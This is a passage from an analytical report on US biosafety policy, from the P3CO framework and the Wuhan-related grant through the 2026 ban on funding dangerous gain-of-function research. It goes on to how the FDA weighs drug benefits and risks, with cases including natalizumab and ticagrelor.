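The select-agent rules legally bind private laboratories, but only for listed pathogens. CDC officials did not add the COVID-19 virus to the list during the pandemic, because hospitals and testing laboratories would have had to report every positive sample and developers of treatments would have had to work in registered laboratories. The law allowed CDC to waive such requirements for at most 60 days. In 2021 the agency listed only certain hybrids of the COVID-19 and SARS viruses, after an institution voluntarily told it about planned experiments. A broader listing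 would have covered more of the dangerous research but also slowed the pandemic response.

### The Wuhan-related grant

In 2014 NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. Part of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers made hybrid bat coronaviruses and found that the hybrids could infect human cells. After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered the project and that HHS should later have reviewed it under P3CO.

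NIH gave two reasons for treating the project as out of scope. Nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people, so they did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen, and NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in humans. Other defenders argued that the hybrids had not gained a function, because the original virus could already infect human cells.

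These defences are compatible, since a virus can infect cells in a dish without being able to spread among people. But the ability to infect human cells is also a reason for caution. The framework's test was whether a pathogen was *likely* to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and for a newly discovered virus there may be no evidence either way. NIH treated this lack of evidence as a reason not to refer the project.

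NIH did see some risk. When a progress report showed that the researchers had made the hybrids, the agency added a condition requiring them to stop if a hybrid outgrew its parent strain by more than a set amount. NIH officials told GAO that they chose growth as a warning sign because data on virulence and transmissibility were lacking. This test was more practical than the framework's because a laboratory can measure growth, but it relied on the grantee to report the results. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored its partners and moved to terminate that part of the award.

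How the pandemic began does not determine whether the rules covered this grant. In December 2024, the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident had probably caused the pandemic, while the minority considered both a natural and a laboratory origin plausible. NIH might have been wrong not to refer the grant even if the virus had a natural origin, and a laboratory origin would not by itself show that this project was responsible.

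### The 2024 policy

On 6 May 2024 the White House published a policy to replace the P3CO guidance, the HHS framework and the dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014. It divided the research needing oversight into two categories.

Category 1 was dual-use research of concern. The earlier policies had covered 15 pathogens and toxins, and the new one covered all 68 on the select-agent list plus most of those in the two highest NIH risk groups. To qualify, an experiment also had to be one of nine types, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. The researcher's institution would assess the risks and benefits, and a senior official at the funding agency would decide.

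Category 2 replaced P3CO review and covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". It differed from the old definition in several ways:

- The pathogen had only to be likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease, or death, so a virus like the one behind COVID-19 could qualify.
- Defeating existing immunity counted as an enhancement, alongside greater transmissibility or virulence.
- The starting organism did not have to be dangerous to humans, because the test was what the experiment would produce.
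- Surveillance and vaccine work lost their blanket exemptions, though officials could make exceptions in a public health emergency.

For both categories, researchers first had to identify their own projects. Their institution then checked the classification and prepared a risk-benefit analysis. Category 2 proposals went on to a department-level panel, and an official of at least assistant-secretary rank made the final decision. The government would report each year on the Category 2 projects it reviewed, and could withdraw funding from institutions that broke the rules.

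Parker welcomed the broader scope but expected universities to struggle with a 36-page policy and 85 pages of guidance that came without funding. He noted that the definition of "reasonably anticipated" still relied heavily on expert judgement, and that it was unclear who would catch a project its researcher failed to flag. The policy did not require laboratories to report accidents, and Parker thought it weakened oversight of privately funded work at institutions that also received federal money. The 2014 policy had extended federal oversight to such work, but the new one required only an assurance that the institution applied the same internal controls.

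The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). In January 2025 the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that were not yet in force, and two months later the government had still not decided whether the policy would go ahead. In 2026 the government replaced the policy with a ban on federal funding for a defined category of dangerous research.

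### Why there were so few referrals

Four referrals in seven years could mean that researchers rarely proposed such work, that the definition excluded most of it, or that NIH failed to refer projects that qualified.

P3CO's definition probably explains most of the low number of reviews. It required both traits where the 2014 pause had required only one, and it exempted vaccine work. NIH had identified 21 projects with experiments subject to the pause, and only two of them reached the panel in 2018. Some of that difference must have other causes, since NIH exempted certain urgent studies during the pause and some grants may have ended. The NSABB had intended only a small subset of research to need extra review, so the short list was partly by design.

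Restraint by researchers may also have played a part. By Fouchier's count, just over a handful of laboratories did the ferret experiments at the centre of the dispute. The years of delay and the fate of the 2019 proposal may have discouraged others from applying. Direct evidence for this is scarce because unproposed projects leave no record and HHS did not report how many applicants withdrew after a referral.

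Missed referrals are the hardest explanation to test. Parker took the low number as a sign that NIAID had trouble identifying relevant projects, but a well-run system with such a narrow definition might produce the same number. GAO found that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, but this does not show that NIAID wrongly kept any back. The Wuhan-related grant does not settle the matter either, because NIH considered the definition and concluded that the project fell outside it.

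HHS could have investigated by having independent reviewers read a random sample of the pathogen grants that NIAID had not referred. This would not have been very expensive, since researchers had already screened thousands of NIH project summaries for dual-use concerns by 2012. HHS told GAO only that it would consider ways to improve the framework and neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation to define "reasonably anticipated".

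## The 2026 US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

The 2024 policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. Universities had already prepared to follow the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order, and bars federal funding for a category called dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research.

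### The suspensions of 2025

The White House's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also called for agencies to suspend DGOF funding at least until the new policy was complete. It defined DGOF research by seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and by the potential for "significant societal consequences", a phrase it did not define. The order applied to any infectious agent or toxin, not only the viruses that the 2014 pause had covered.

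NIH stopped accepting applications for such work after 7 May. On 18 June, it announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would terminate DGOF projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all the others. Grant holders had 12 days to search their own projects for work that NIH had missed. The order allowed exceptions if agencies reported them to the White House, but NIH refused to accept requests for any.

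By late July NIH had suspended dozens of grants. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspended grants included research long recognised as essential to public health. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts the total at 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

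Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd target for a rule about catastrophic outbreaks. But a study of drug resistance, a central problem in tuberculosis research, can match one of the seven outcomes without posing any risk of a pandemic. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, pointed out that the suspended awards had passed peer review and complied with the existing biohazard rules. This is weak evidence that the work was safe enough, since the order's premise was that those rules were too lax. The group's better argument was that officials were treating almost any work on a pathogen as an attempt to make it more dangerous, and that a permanent policy written the same way would end many necessary studies.

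### What the policy prohibits

The policy of the United States Government (2026) keeps the order's list with small changes. Research is DGOF if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

1. The agent becomes more harmful. This includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that natural life uses.
2. Immunity or a vaccine becomes less effective against it.
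3. It resists drugs or other measures used in medicine or farming, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate.
5. It infects different hosts or tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again, as when scientists reconstructed the 1918 flu virus.

The list closely resembles the seven effects in the 2012 policy on dual-use research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) traces most of the list to the National Research Council's 2004 report. (Simon Wain-Hobson is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky pathogen research.) The older policies used such lists to select projects for review. The new policy has no list of pathogens and bars federal funding for any research that meets its definition.

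Besides having an outcome on the list, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The spread of dangerous information can also count.

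For research that meets this second condition, the treatment depends on how likely a listed outcome is.

| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| The researchers seek it, achieve it or run a "substantial risk" of it | Prohibited |
| Experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" ("potential DGOF research") | Possible after outside review |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | No DGOF review |

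The policy gives no number for any of these levels and does not define "substantial risk". It also sets no minimum probability for the societal consequences, which only have to be possible. On a literal reading, whether an experiment is DGOF therefore does not depend on the quality of the laboratory's containment, since even an excellent laboratory could have an accident. Officials would not need the accident rates that Fouchier and his critics could not agree on, but a laboratory would gain nothing under the definition by becoming safer.

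The policy separately prohibits federal funding for any life-science research in a country of concern, whereas the executive order had targeted research there that could reasonably pose a threat. The order gives China as an example, so officials would no longer need to decide whether bat coronavirus hybrids met a definition before refusing to fund work in Wuhan. In other countries with inadequate oversight, research that could pose a threat needs a risk assessment first.

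### From attestation to decision

The process for laboratory research in the United States has five main steps.

1. The researcher decides whether a proposed project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the research institution certifies the application.
2. If the project may qualify, the researcher and a committee at the institution write an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
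3. If a funding agency is considering the proposal, it checks the attestation. The researcher and committee then write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which must include any changes to the experiments needed to keep them from becoming DGOF.
4. A single independent third-party review body, serving the whole government, makes a recommendation. It should do so within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in a declared emergency or a case critical to national security.
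5. The agency makes the funding decision. If it funds the work, the institution's committee checks compliance with the plan at least once a year.

Researchers must keep evaluating their work after they receive funding. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, they must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

Under P3CO, nobody outside the funding agency checked the proposals it decided not to refer. Each year, the new review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of "negative" attestations, in which a researcher states that a project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF. If it audited the full 25%, it would have a 68% chance of examining at least one of four false attestations. But the policy sets no minimum, and the real share will probably be much lower, because 25% would amount to thousands of files a year at NIH alone.

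An institution or researcher that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Compliance also becomes a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from those who obtain its money through false statements. Funding can be lost for failing to recognise and report unanticipated dangerous gain-of-function results, as well as for deliberately false attestation.

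A researcher who is unsure therefore risks much more by attesting "no" than by accepting a review. The P3CO panel reviewed very few projects, and the new body could easily get too many.

### Benefits inside the definition

The policy appears to leave room for weighing benefits against risks, although its opening suggests that reviewers need only identify research in a banned category. It opens by stating that in some clear cases the benefits of research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such work "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition of DGOF research states that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, and that "this potential positive benefit should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". The footnote is attached to the phrase about societal consequences, which is part of the test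 for whether research is DGOF, so an experiment that matches one of the seven outcomes can apparently fall outside the ban if its value for countermeasures is large enough.

The drafters had good reason to allow for this, because the resistance tests that Gryphon considered critical for new antiviral drugs are designed to produce the third outcome on the list. Without the footnote, researchers could protect this work only by arguing that the resistant virus could not cause serious harm, which is a hard case to make for a dangerous virus.

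The footnote does not mention better disease surveillance or scientific understanding, so those benefits appear not to count. This makes the rule stricter than P3CO, whose reviewers could consider any benefit to society. Even so, the H5N1 experiments show how hard it could be to keep the exception narrow. Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting them, and they clearly fit the outcomes on transmissibility and hosts. But a researcher proposing similar work could cite the footnote, because Gryphon accepted that such results inform the choice of vaccine strains. The policy gives no scale for weighing help with a vaccine against the risk of a pandemic, and the researcher making the attestation has to decide first.

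### What the review body decides

P3CO's panel had to judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks. According to the policy's summary of the funding rules, the new body has the narrower task of ensuring that a potential DGOF project does not meet the definition of DGOF research.

The difference matters for weak projects. Suppose a study has a small but non-trivial chance of making an animal virus more transmissible and would teach scientists very little. A P3CO panel could have recommended against funding it because the benefit was too small. The new body, which considers only the narrower question, would recommend funding if it judged that the chance was not "substantial", and only ordinary peer review could then stop the study.

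But elsewhere the policy requires the body to base its recommendation on the full risk-benefit assessment and the project's plans for preventing DGOF research. The two passages are compatible if the assessment serves only as evidence of whether a project meets the definition, and the footnote means that the body needs some information about benefits anyway. But experts who receive a full risk-benefit assessment will probably judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks and act on that judgment. The policy lets the body write its own charter and criteria, so it could either apply only the definition or also weigh risks against benefits.

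The body is more open than its predecessor. The government must name its members, who must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish its recommendations each year, with sensitive details removed. But the funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and the agencies do not have to follow its recommendations.

### The arguments over the ban

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, presents the policy mainly as a simplification. It says the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard" that makes researchers, institutions and agencies all accountable. ASPR also expects the outside review body to help restore public trust.

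A better argument for a ban than simplicity is that a funder may be able to identify a small class of experiments whose risks might be enormous and whose benefits are doubtful. Refusing all of them would then give up little, and the funder would not have to repeat for each one the comparison that Gryphon could not complete. This argument works only if the class is small and recognisable. The seven outcomes alone cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology, so almost all the narrowing depends on the phrase about societal consequences.

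Wain-Hobson welcomes the intermediate category because it leaves doubtful cases to somebody's judgment, which is also why critics dislike it. He thinks no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) also challenges defenders of the research to give one example in which dangerous gain-of-function work, as opposed to gain-of-function work in general, helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. Gryphon's resistance studies seem to be examples. He could reply that most of them were never dangerous, but then the ban needs a way to identify the dangerous ones in advance.

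Some supporters of tighter control share this worry. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told Huxiu's source that the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, accused the government of trying to chill all research on infectious disease. The text does not show such an intention, and it explicitly protects the development of countermeasures, but the policy could discourage research without anyone intending it. Vague definitions and a possible five-year exclusion give universities a reason to avoid borderline work, and the suspended tuberculosis projects show that officials have already read similar wording broadly.

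RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt a transparent decision framework with defined criteria for DGOF. This would answer much of the objection to vagueness and let people criticize the criteria before agencies used them to decide on a project, which the closed P3CO process never allowed.

### Late guidance and paused projects

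The government was due to establish the review body by 18 October 2026, and agencies were due to issue guidance by 17 November. Neither appears to have been announced by early December. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy under future developments and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. Its newest entry was dated 16 November, so it is weak evidence about later events. Another passage in the policy contradicts the November deadline, giving agencies 180 days to issue guidance, or until mid-January 2027.

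NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on 28 July, keeps the projects NIH flagged in 2025 paused until the agency's own requirements are in place. NIH will lift the suspension once both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist. By late November 2026 there was still no route for acceptable research to resume, and some of these projects had been on hold for about 17 months, including work that the review body might approve quickly.

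### Private research and the Risky Research Review Act

The policy covers privately funded research only indirectly. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research each year. Laboratories without federal money are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight, but the policy warns that failing to do so could affect their eligibility for federal funds later. Executive Order 14292 had called for a strategy on non-federal research within 180 days, along with any legislative proposal needed. In July 2026 the policy still assigned the question to an interagency working group and stated that stopping all such research would require new law.

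A bill before Congress addresses a different weakness, which is that funding agencies still control the decision. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, and bar other agencies from funding high-risk life-science research without the board's approval. This resembles the separate authority that Parker had wanted. The July 2026 review body can only advise, and a later administration could abolish it with a new policy, but only Congress could abolish a board created by statute.

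## How the FDA weighs the benefits and risks of a drug

The FDA has no numerical scale for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, and neither do the officials who apply the July 2026 policy on pathogen research. The FDA does have a legal standard, results from clinical trials and decades of practice. In *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*, Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026) report that the FDA's drug centre makes several hundred major decisions a year about new drugs, new uses for existing ones, and safety measures for drugs already on sale.

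### The legal standard

By law, a new drug must have substantial evidence of effectiveness and be safe for the uses on its label. The FDA considers both the quality and the quantity of the evidence for effectiveness. The law does not define "safe", and the FDA interprets it by weighing a drug's benefits against its risks. *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013), the agency's plan for making its decisions more systematic, describes this weighing as the basis of those decisions.

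The FDA can accept more risk in return for more benefit, so it can approve a drug that kills a few patients if it saves many more. But it cannot approve even a harmless drug without substantial evidence that it works. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA encourages companies to study which risks patients would accept, but adds that such a study could not make up for a lack of this evidence.

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the whole group of patients the company intends to treat. It may refuse a drug that some patients would want to take, for example if the benefit is modest for most people, the harm is serious and irreversible, and doctors cannot predict who will do well. If doctors can identify the patients most likely to benefit, the FDA can approve the drug only for them. For some products, such as vaccines and controlled substances, it also considers effects on people other than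 the patient, including those who might misuse the drug.

Approval therefore depends heavily on what the label covers. A company whose drug is too dangerous at a high dose may win approval for a lower one. A drug with serious risks has a better chance if it works in patients whom other treatments have failed, or if patients can tell within weeks whether it is helping and stop if it isn't.

### The framework

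In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended that the FDA develop a systematic way to weigh risks and benefits. The agency published its reviews of approved drugs, but they were long and technical, and outsiders often struggled to follow the reasoning. In 2009 the FDA began studying difficult past decisions and interviewing the staff who had made them. The resulting framework put the considerations that reviewers already used into a standard form.

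In 2012, Congress required the FDA to use a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework", but specified that this would not alter the criteria for approving a drug. The law therefore changed how the FDA organises and explains its judgment.

The framework is a table with four rows, followed by an overall conclusion.

1. **Analysis of condition.** Reviewers describe how severe the disease is, how it progresses, and which of its effects matter most to patients.
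2. **Current treatment options.** They summarise how well existing treatments work, including surgery and drugs that doctors prescribe outside their approved uses, and which patients those treatments fail.
3. **Benefit.** They give the size of the effect in trials, how certain it is and how long it lasts. They also consider whether the trials measured something that matters to patients, and whether the results would hold for people unlike those in the trials.
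4. **Risk and risk management.** They record how severe, common and reversible each harm is, whether doctors could predict or prevent it, and which safety measures would help.

The first two rows describe the disease and its existing treatments, so reviewers can reuse them for the next drug for the same disease. Reviewers judge the benefits and risks in the other two rows against this background, so the FDA tolerates less risk from a drug when safer treatments exist. It is also likely to tolerate less risk from preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy.

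Each row has two columns. Reviewers use the first, "Evidence and Uncertainties", to record the facts, the gaps in them and any assumptions they made to fill those gaps. They use the second, "Conclusions and Reasons", to explain how they interpreted that evidence. Eggers and colleagues describe the first column as scientific facts and the second as value-laden judgments.

Separating the facts from their importance helps because experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about how much they matter. The FDA gives the example of a new drug that works about as well as existing ones but has somewhat worse side effects. One expert might think an extra option worth having, and another might want proof that the drug works where others have failed. More trial data of the same kind would not settle that disagreement. By contrast, when the NSABB split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper, its members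 disagreed about both the facts and their importance, and outsiders had to rely on a summary to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

The separation is not perfect, since a reviewer who decides which harms to list in the table is already making a judgment. The framework partly allows for this by having reviewers at successive levels draw up their own versions. The senior official who signs the decision completes the final version, which was meant to record any disagreement within the team and how they resolved it.

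The FDA accepts more uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no good treatment. Trials for rare diseases, for example, are often small because there are few patients to enrol. Small trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 600 people has a 55% chance of including no one who has it. Giving the drug to 3,000 people reduces that chance to 5%, but few companies could run a trial that large for a rare disease. Some harms will therefore appear only after approval.

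### Options between approval and refusal

The FDA's most common tool for managing risk is the label. It can list which patients should not take the drug, limit the approved uses, or carry a "boxed warning" about the most serious dangers. The agency can also require a leaflet that explains the risks to patients in plain language.

If labelling is not enough, the FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a power Congress gave it in 2007. A REMS can allow only specially certified doctors to prescribe a drug, or require patients to have regular tests to receive it. By law, the FDA can require a REMS only if it is necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. These rules also burden patients and may keep some from getting a drug that would help them. Eggers and colleagues describe a separate planning tool that staff use to consider these burdens and how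 well a measure would work in ordinary clinics.

An untested safety plan adds uncertainty. A company may promise that monthly blood tests will catch liver damage early, but patients skip tests and doctors forget to order them. The FDA therefore encourages companies to include their safety measures in the clinical trials and to choose measures that ordinary clinics could carry out.

The third option is to approve the drug and require further study, either a new trial or an analysis of what happens to people who take it. After approval the agency also receives reports of side effects from companies, doctors and patients. It can then revise the label, add or lift a REMS, or, rarely, withdraw the drug from the market.

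In 2020 the FDA used several of these options for montelukast, a drug for asthma and allergic rhinitis (hay fever and similar allergies) that many children take. Reports had linked the drug to psychiatric side effects, though nobody had established that it caused them. The FDA added a boxed warning and narrowed the approved use for allergic rhinitis, which is bothersome but less serious than asthma and has more treatments. The evidence of harm was the same for both conditions, so the FDA's different decisions came from the first two rows of the framework, the seriousness of the condition and the other treatments available.

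### Natalizumab

The FDA's assessment of a drug can change as evidence arrives, as it did with natalizumab, sold as Tysabri. The FDA approved the drug in 2004 for relapsing forms of multiple sclerosis, a disease that attacks the nervous system and gradually disables people. The trial results were promising, and the known side effects were acceptable.

A few months later, two patients taking the drug developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that is often fatal. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2005, suspended its trials and began a safety investigation. Investigators reviewed 3,116 patients who had taken the drug for an average of 18 months and confirmed three cases of PML. The risk over that period was therefore about 1 in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

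In the meantime AFFIRM, a two-year trial comparing natalizumab with a placebo, had finished. Disability worsened and stayed worse in 17% of patients taking the drug and 29% of those taking the placebo. The drug also cut the relapse rate by about two-thirds.

The FDA had not yet developed its framework when it reconsidered the drug in 2006. The table below is a reconstruction of how the decision might have looked in that format, not an FDA document.

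| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Multiple sclerosis causes relapses and growing disability. | The disease is serious enough to justify substantial risk. |
| Current treatment options | Other drugs exist but appear less effective. AFFIRM did not compare natalizumab with them directly. | Some patients still need a better treatment. |
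| Benefit | Disability worsened in 17% of patients, against 29% on placebo, over two years. Relapses fell by about two-thirds. Longer-term benefit is unknown. | The benefit is large and matters to patients. |
| Risk and risk management | PML affected about 1 patient in 1,000 over 18 months (range 0.2 to 2.8). The risk after longer treatment is unknown. Regular check-ups might catch cases early. | The risk is acceptable with restricted distribution, monitoring and a follow-up study. |
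| Conclusion | | The benefits outweigh the risks under these conditions. |

For every 1,000 patients treated for two years, natalizumab prevents a lasting increase in disability in about 120. If the infection rate is constant, about 1.3 develop PML. By this rough comparison, the drug is worth taking unless a patient considers PML more than 90 times as bad as a lasting increase in disability.

The ratio is lower under more cautious assumptions. If an existing drug would have achieved half the benefit and the infection rate is at the top of its range, natalizumab spares only 60 additional patients and causes 3.7 infections. A patient could reasonably find that ratio, about 16 to 1, too low for an infection that often kills.

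The FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back. Patients and relatives had told them how much it had helped, and many patients were willing to accept the risk of PML. Their testimony was relevant because patients receive both the benefit and the harm. But people who travel to a hearing to defend a drug are likely to be those it has helped most. The FDA now recommends formal preference studies with broad and representative samples, which would better show how typical such views are.

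Natalizumab returned in 2006 under a programme in which only registered doctors and infusion centres could give it to enrolled patients. Doctors had to examine the patients regularly, and the manufacturer had to run a study of the infection risk. The risk later proved to be higher after longer treatment and much lower in patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML. Doctors could then use a blood test to estimate a patient's risk, which they could not do in 2004.

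The approval in 2004 was not necessarily a mistake. Nobody had yet seen the infection in the trials when the FDA approved the drug, according to the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, in which Jim Smith, an official in its drug centre, discusses the case. The decision could be sound on the evidence available and still need revising within months.

### Why the FDA does not use a score

Smith also said that there is "no set formula" for these decisions, because each is specific to its case. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, a group of large drug makers spent more than a decade pressing the FDA to adopt a quantitative formula. The agency has made some changes in response but has kept its basic approach.

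The main candidate is multi-criteria decision analysis. Experts list the outcomes that matter, score each option from 0 to 100 on each outcome, and give each outcome a weight that reflects its importance. The total for an option is

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + ...

and the option with the highest total comes out best. The experts then change the weights to see whether the ranking changes.

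Suppose a drug prevents 10 heart attacks and causes 15 major bleeds per 1,000 patients. If all events count equally, it does more harm than good. If a heart attack is twice as bad as a bleed, the benefit is equivalent to preventing 20 bleeds and exceeds the harm. The benefit and harm are equal when a heart attack is 1.5 times as bad as a bleed, so experts only need to agree on whether the weight is above or below 1.5, not on its exact value.

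The FDA faced a similar problem in 2019, when a company sought approval to market the blood-thinning drug ticagrelor to prevent first heart attacks and strokes. Trial data suggested that the bleeds and other harms it caused outnumbered the heart attacks and strokes it prevented. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* (Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips, 2022) describes the response as the FDA's first use of multi-criteria decision analysis. Staff scored the drug and a placebo on six outcomes, including cardiovascular death and major bleeding, and reviewers weighted the outcomes. The analysis favoured the drug for patients at high risk, and the FDA approved it for them.

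In its 2013 plan, the FDA gave three reasons for not routinely using models that assign numerical weights to benefits and risks. It called the weights "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary". It worried that a complex model would hide the regulator's reasoning. It also thought such models were best suited to yes-or-no decisions, whereas many drug approvals depend on conditions that reduce the risk.

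The first two reasons are not very convincing. A reviewer who approves a drug without using numbers has still decided how much bleeding a prevented heart attack is worth. An unstated weight is no less arbitrary than a stated one, and it is harder to criticise. The third reason is better, though analysts could score each set of conditions as a separate option.

A stronger argument for the qualitative approach is that most decisions are probably not close. If a drug clearly works and has no serious risks, reasonable changes to the weights will not change the answer, and scoring only takes up time. The 2023 guidance accordingly treats extra quantitative analysis as an aid for complex trade-offs that does not determine the decision. In practice, the FDA quantifies the effects of nearly every drug but only occasionally assigns numbers to how important those effects are.

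The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the European Union, has taken a similar position. After a project that ran from 2009 to 2011, it adopted an eight-step checklist and added an "effects table" to its assessment reports. The table summarises a drug's main favourable and unfavourable effects so readers can compare their sizes, but it does not add them up. Two of the steps, which have no row of their own in the FDA's framework, require assessors to consider the agency's attitude to risk for the drug in question and whether the decision is consistent with earlier ones.

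The EMA sometimes supplements the checklist with scores. When the maker of Gardasil, a human papillomavirus vaccine, sought to add anal cancer prevention to its approved uses, it submitted an analysis that scored vaccination 66 and no vaccination 46. Changing the assumptions made little difference. The scores are valid only within that comparison, so nobody could use 66 as a general pass mark or compare it with a cancer drug's score. Chisholm and colleagues favour much wider use of the method, chiefly because anyone can inspect each judgment and update it when new data arrive.

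One outside group has tried to turn the FDA's framework into a score. *Predicting Regulatory Product Approvals* covers 220 new products that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2019, of which 185 had a published framework. The method subtracts a score for remaining risk from a score for benefit, on the principle that the FDA should approve any product with a positive result. Because the sample includes only approved products, the study cannot show whether the method would have identified products that the FDA rejected.

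### Better decisions or better explanations

The most detailed evaluation of the framework examined how well it explains decisions. The FDA hired a contractor, Eastern Research Group, to study 43 applications the agency received in the year from March 2015, and summarised the results in *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018). The contractor found a framework in 87% of the 142 review documents it read. It also interviewed 104 FDA staff, 45 company representatives and 154 others, including patients and doctors. On average, each group rated the completed frameworks between "good" and "excellent" for clarity.

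To test accuracy in one part of the study, an FDA expert who had not seen the original frameworks wrote new ones from the detailed reviews, and the two versions matched well. This is good evidence that the frameworks summarise the reviews faithfully, but it does not show that the decisions themselves were sound.

Staff agreed less about whether the framework helped them think. Three-quarters saw some value in it for organising their reasoning or recording it concisely. The other quarter thought its main use was to explain decisions to outsiders. Danielle Friend of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, commented that the FDA's stated goals for the framework emphasised communicating decisions rather than the process of making them. Both goals do concern how clearly other people can understand the FDA's reasoning.

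Other reviews have also focused on communication. The trade publication BioCentury looked at frameworks for 70 products in 2017 and concluded that they seemed to be making approval decisions more transparent. Lackey, Thompson and Eggers analysed which factors review teams cited in their frameworks for every novel drug approved in 2017 and 2018.

The evidence for better decisions consists mostly of individual cases. Eggers and colleagues report that the ticagrelor analysis led reviewers to re-examine important uncertainties and approve the drug with more confidence. In 2023 the FDA considered whether to approve the first contraceptive pill for sale without a prescription, but flaws in the company's study made it hard to tell whether buyers would take the pill correctly. Staff used the participants' previous contraceptive methods to estimate how many pregnancies would occur without the pill.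 This reassured the official responsible that fewer pregnancies would occur with it.

In both examples, the analysis addressed a question that mattered to the decision. But Eggers worked on the framework at the FDA, and greater confidence does not show that a decision was right. Both examples also come from the specialist team that grew out of the framework project, and an ordinary reviewer who fills in the table does not get the same help.

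A better test would compare drugs that the FDA reviewed before and after its drug centre introduced the framework in March 2015, and count how many later needed a boxed warning or left the market. The results would still be hard to interpret because such events are uncommon, the FDA changed other things over the same period, and a drug can have these problems even when the decision to approve it was reasonable, as happened with natalizumab.

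The FDA committed to begin a second evaluation in 2021 that would also examine how reviewers across the agency apply the framework. It issued its final guidance in October 2023. According to a Federal Register notice (2023), the changes from the 2021 draft were clarifications and editorial corrections. In July 2026 Eggers and colleagues still cited that guidance as the account of the FDA's approach.

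The FDA's practice has changed more than its guidance, particularly in the use of evidence from patients. The Evidence Base's *FDA report examines patient experience data in drug development and regulatory review* describes a study of 800 reviews of successful applications from February 2021 to December 2025. Almost two-thirds of the reviews mentioned such evidence, and the share reached 85% in 2025 for entirely new drugs. Evidence mentioned in a review did not necessarily affect the decision, and FDA reviewers complained that some of it came from poorly designed interviews.

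The FDA also still uses the framework less after approval than before it. Eggers and colleagues see an opportunity to use the same table from a drug's development through its years on the market. If a new danger appeared, reviewers would then have the original reasoning and could see which assumption had failed.

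## Opioid painkillers and harm to people who are not patients

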